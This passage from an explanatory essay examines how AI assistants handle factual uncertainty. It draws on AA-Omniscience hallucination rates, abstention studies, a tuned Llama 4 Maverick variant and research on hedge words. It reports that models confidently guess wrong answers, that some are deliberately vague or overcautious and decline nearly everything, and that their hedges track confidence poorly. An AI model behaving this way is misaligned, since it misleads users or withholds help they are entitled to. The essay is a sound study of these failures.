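Withholding whole answers looks excellent on accuracy alone, so both measures are needed to show how much it loses. They also show that coarsening added little in this case. The figures imply that the last policy kept the same number of original claims as deletion did, plus only about 260 more in coarser form, around 2% of the total. GPT-5.4's claims were mostly supported to begin with, so there were few to coarsen.

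Goren and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked whether selective abstraction made answers more useful. Three AI judges with the ability to look up facts compared 100 edited answers with the originals, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the edited answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority on 25. The result depended heavily on the model. For gpt-oss-120b, the judges preferred the edited answer in 18 of 20 comparisons and never preferred the original. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, they preferred the edited answer three times and the original 12 times, often because the two were equally accurate and the original contained more detail.

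## What released assistants do

A released assistant's behaviour reflects all of its training, so that behaviour alone can't show what preference training contributed. But if preference training always pushed assistants toward guessing, or always toward evasion, released assistants should resemble one another.

### How often assistants guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test called AA-Omniscience because most tests give models no reason to admit ignorance, the same complaint that Kalai and colleagues make. The current version asks 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, with no answer options to choose from. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

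wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of questions to which a model gave a wrong answer, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rates for OpenAI's two newest models. The firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gives the figures for that model at high effort and for Claude Opus 5.5. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

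| Assistant | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The Claude Fable figure is calculated from two other results. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong and the remaining 9% partially or not at all. Wrong answers made up about 57% (12/21) of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

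These are among the strongest assistants available, and preference training is standard practice at the companies that make them. When the assistants don't know the answer, some guess more than half the time and others almost never do. Google got the rate down to 4%, which is hard to explain if preference training forces assistants to guess, and the rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are just as hard to explain if it forces them to be evasive. The spread is good evidence that preference training doesn't always push assistants the same way, or at least that other training can override its effect.

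The results don't show which training stage lowered the guessing rate. Google may have used different preference data, or penalized wrong answers during reinforcement learning on checkable questions. When Amatya and colleagues trained models with KnowRL's reward, some refused nearly everything and one refused almost nothing, so the guessing rate can be low without any change in what raters prefer. The rate also seems to depend partly on how a model is run, since Gemini 4 Carbon guessed less at medium effort than at high.

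### Why a high rate can belong to a careful model

The rate depends on what a model knows as well as on how willing it is to guess, so it is easy to misread. Two assistants could both answer only when they are 90% sure, and be right 90% of the time when they do, yet have very different rates. If the first is 90% sure on 50 questions out of 100 and has no idea about the rest, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50. Its rate is 5 out of the 55 it didn't get right, or 9%. If the second is 90% sure on all 100, it gets 90 right and 10 wrong and declines none. It is far more useful, but its rate is 100%.

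A model can get a low rate by knowing little and declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, the lowest after the two Gemini models. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

In the same earlier results, Claude Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, which implies 24 wrong answers per 100 questions and a rate of about 73%. Its successor gave half as many wrong answers, but its rate fell by less than a quarter because the number of questions it didn't answer correctly also fell. The firm removed some easy questions in October, so the two sets of results may not be strictly comparable.

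For a user, the number of wrong answers per 100 questions matters more than the rate. Gemini 4's accuracy isn't among these figures, but the three highest net scores all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, and the third is 64. For a model with a 4% rate to score no more than that, it must answer at most about 65% of the questions correctly:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
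|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | at most 65 | at least 1 | at least 33 |

Gemini's caution therefore has a drawback, and which assistant is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Claude scores higher. If it cancels out three, Claude's total drops to 43, and Gemini would beat it if Gemini's accuracy was above about 49%. If it cancels out nine, Claude's total is negative, and it would have scored higher by declining every question.

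A year earlier, few models met even the most lenient of these standards. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models tested had a positive net score. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, mostly because of its greater knowledge.

### Partial answers and other gaps

AA-Omniscience comes closer than most tests to measuring false precision, but it doesn't measure specificity. For example, a question might ask for the year a bridge opened, and the assistant might reply "the 1930s". If the grader counts that as a partial answer, it lowers the hallucination rate exactly as much as "I don't know" does and adds nothing to accuracy. A model could therefore get the same published rate of 4% by naming the right decade, writing a paragraph with no date or openly declining to answer.

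The formula has no separate category for hedges either. If the bridge opened in 1934, "It was definitely 1937" and "I think 1937, but please check" both count as wrong, though the second does much less harm. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers questions it can't get right, however it words the answer.

Combining scores like this can also create odd incentives. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and not guessing, measured as 1 minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. Suppose a model has Claude Fable 5.2's results on 1,000 questions: 790 right, 120 wrong and 90 declined. The two components together are worth 10.043 points. If the model learns the answer to one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises, but its 120 errors become a larger share of the questions it didn't get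 right, which fall from 210 to 209. The total drops to 10.039. The effect is tiny, but a developer who optimized for this index would gain nothing from teaching such a model to answer one more question correctly. The net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, would rise.

Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within a few hours. OpenAI also lowered the rate for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2% rate for GPT-6 Astra and the 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra needn't conflict, since a rate calculated over all answers to ordinary questions would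 be much lower than one calculated only over hard questions that the model got wrong or skipped.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini over time

AA-Omniscience covers only factual questions. Findeis and colleagues, whose audit found that raters tend to favour confident and verbose answers, also compared how released assistants answer ordinary requests. They gave 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena to successive versions of three model families over about a year: Claude from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.7, GPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 Chat, and Gemini from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. An AI labeller then compared each answer, trait by trait, with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt.

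The model families didn't change in a common direction. They were similar throughout on some traits, such as raising ethical considerations, and converged on a few, including how much they complimented the user. On other traits, such as the use of bold and italics, they differed from one another and from one version to the next. The GPT family changed more between versions than Claude or Gemini did.

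Human taste presumably didn't shift as fast as GPT's style did, so it doesn't easily explain changes between versions within a family. The developers' choices, including which data they collected and what they told raters to reward, seem more likely to explain them. But the comparison is relative to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether all three families are more confident than their base models. It also isn't reliable enough to settle which family sounds most confident. The labeller was a Gemini model. The researchers found its bias toward its own family too small to change the overall pattern, but a second labeller rated GPT-5.1 Chat's confidence differently.

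### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta accidentally provided a more controlled comparison. On 5 April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, and around the same time an experimental version appeared on Chatbot Arena. Users noticed that the two behaved differently. Findeis and colleagues had no access to the experimental version, so they took a set of its answers that Chatbot Arena had published, gave the same prompts to the public version, and compared each pair of answers.

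They used the same strength measure as for human choices. Here it amounts to the share of pairs in which the Arena version showed more of a trait, minus the share in which the public version did:

| Trait | Strength in the Arena version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | +0.97 |
| More enthusiastic tone | +0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | +0.95 |
| More concise | −0.75 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
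| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |

The Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs, although visitors to Chatbot Arena choose the more verbose answer only 58% of the time. If Meta tuned this version to win their votes, training turned a mild preference among voters into a nearly universal tendency in the model. The mathematics of preference training shows how a small preference can be amplified in this way.

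Admissions of uncertainty hardly changed. The confidence interval, −0.06 to −0.01, just excludes zero, so the Arena version probably admitted uncertainty slightly less. The change may be small partly because most answers contained no such admission. In Findeis and colleagues' larger Arena sample, the two answers differed on this trait in 27% of pairs. If the same was true here, the Arena version admitted more uncertainty in about 44% of those pairs. That is close to the 41% of the time that voters chose such answers, and far above the zero that strong optimization could produce.

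So an assistant's answers can become far longer and livelier while admitting doubt about as often as before, which is a reason not to treat length as a sign of overconfidence. The comparison doesn't test preference training, because both versions were finished assistants and the study has no information about how Meta trained either one. The reported traits also don't include specificity, so the extra text could have been exact details, general remarks or emojis.

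### Do hedges follow a model's confidence?

An assistant that hedges often may still hedge the wrong claims. Judging its hedges by how people use the same words isn't entirely fair, since a model might say "perhaps" whenever it is quite sure. A user could learn to read such a model if it used "perhaps" consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this weaker requirement of consistency on 13 models and 11 datasets.

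To measure how sure a model is of a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and had an AI judge find what share of the new answers contradicted the sentence. Confidence is 1 minus that share. If our assistant gave each date in proportion to how likely it thought that date was, "The bridge opened in 1937" would have a confidence of 0.4 and "The bridge opened in the 1930s" would have 0.8, because an answer of 1934 contradicts the first but not the second. The measure therefore gives an unsure model a higher score when it is less specific.

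A marker's confidence is the average over all the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, then "I think" stands for 0.7 in that dataset. Plain statements count as a marker too. The researchers then checked how well these values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences, and whether the model ranked its markers in the same order from one dataset to another. A rank agreement of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means there was no relation. These are the results for five of the models:

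| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, other datasets | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Each hedge meant roughly the same thing within a dataset, but its meaning varied more across datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 within a dataset to 0.26 across datasets. Someone who had learned from history questions how much confidence "probably" conveys in GPT-5's answers could be off by about a quarter of the scale on another subject. In ten of the 13 models, the same hedge also tended to accompany more confident answers on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations of 0.47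 or more.

The last two columns matter most for users. Rank agreement is high when plain statements are included, but drops sharply for most models when they are left out. So the presence of a hedge is a fairly dependable signal of uncertainty, but the choice of hedge isn't. A user can take "I think 1937" as less certain than "1937", but can't infer much from the difference between "possibly" and "probably". Qwen3 1.7B, one of the smallest models tested, is an exception.

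Each model's markers also stood for similar levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan measured the markers' spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model's markers average 0.8, a spread of 0.08 means that most of them lie within about six percentage points of that average, although the model's confidence in individual answers ran from near 0 to near 1. Those two Gemini models had some of the lowest errors because the confidence behind a marker is easy to predict when all the markers stand for nearly the same level. Larger models, however, tended to show several distinct clusters of values instead of one, so their hedges may separate a few coarse levels of doubt.

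In one respect, these results probably make everyday behaviour look better than it is, because the prompt told the models to answer briefly and to use a marker when they were uncertain, which users rarely ask for. The study also measured confidence by resampling, so a model that gives the same poorly grounded answer every time scores near 1, and a sensible "I think" looks like needless doubt. The study didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it doesn't show whether that training made hedges less informative. A base model that copies people's writing might use hedges no more consistently.

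### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how they want their models to handle uncertainty, and neither company asks for vagueness or overconfidence. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It advises the assistant to mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and warns against excessive hedging.

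A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether an assistant should answer when it has a 40% chance of being right. If a hedged right answer scores 0.8 points, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong answer −0.5, then "I think 1937" averages 0.02, slightly better than not answering. If a hedged wrong answer scores −0.6 instead, the average is −0.04, slightly worse than not answering. Both sets of scores fit the ranking. The ranking also doesn't account for specificity. Read literally, it counts "last century" as a confident right answer, the best outcome.

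Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also says Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague, though it may openly decline to answer. The constitution lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. An assistant that thinks a bridge probably opened in the 1930s is being deliberately vague if it says only "last century", but not if it says "the 1930s" because it doesn't know the year.

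Rater instructions based on either document would discourage both faults that critics complain about. But raters can follow such instructions only if they can tell what the assistant knows, and they usually can't tell from an answer like "1937". InstructGPT's raters were asked to reward humility and may have rewarded hedging instead.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether an assistant meets these standards. When Claude Fable 5.2 answered an AA-Omniscience question in full, it was right about 87% of the time, but the published scores don't record how it worded those answers. It sounded surer than it should have if it stated them all plainly, but it did roughly what the constitution asks if it hedged mainly the ones that turned out wrong.
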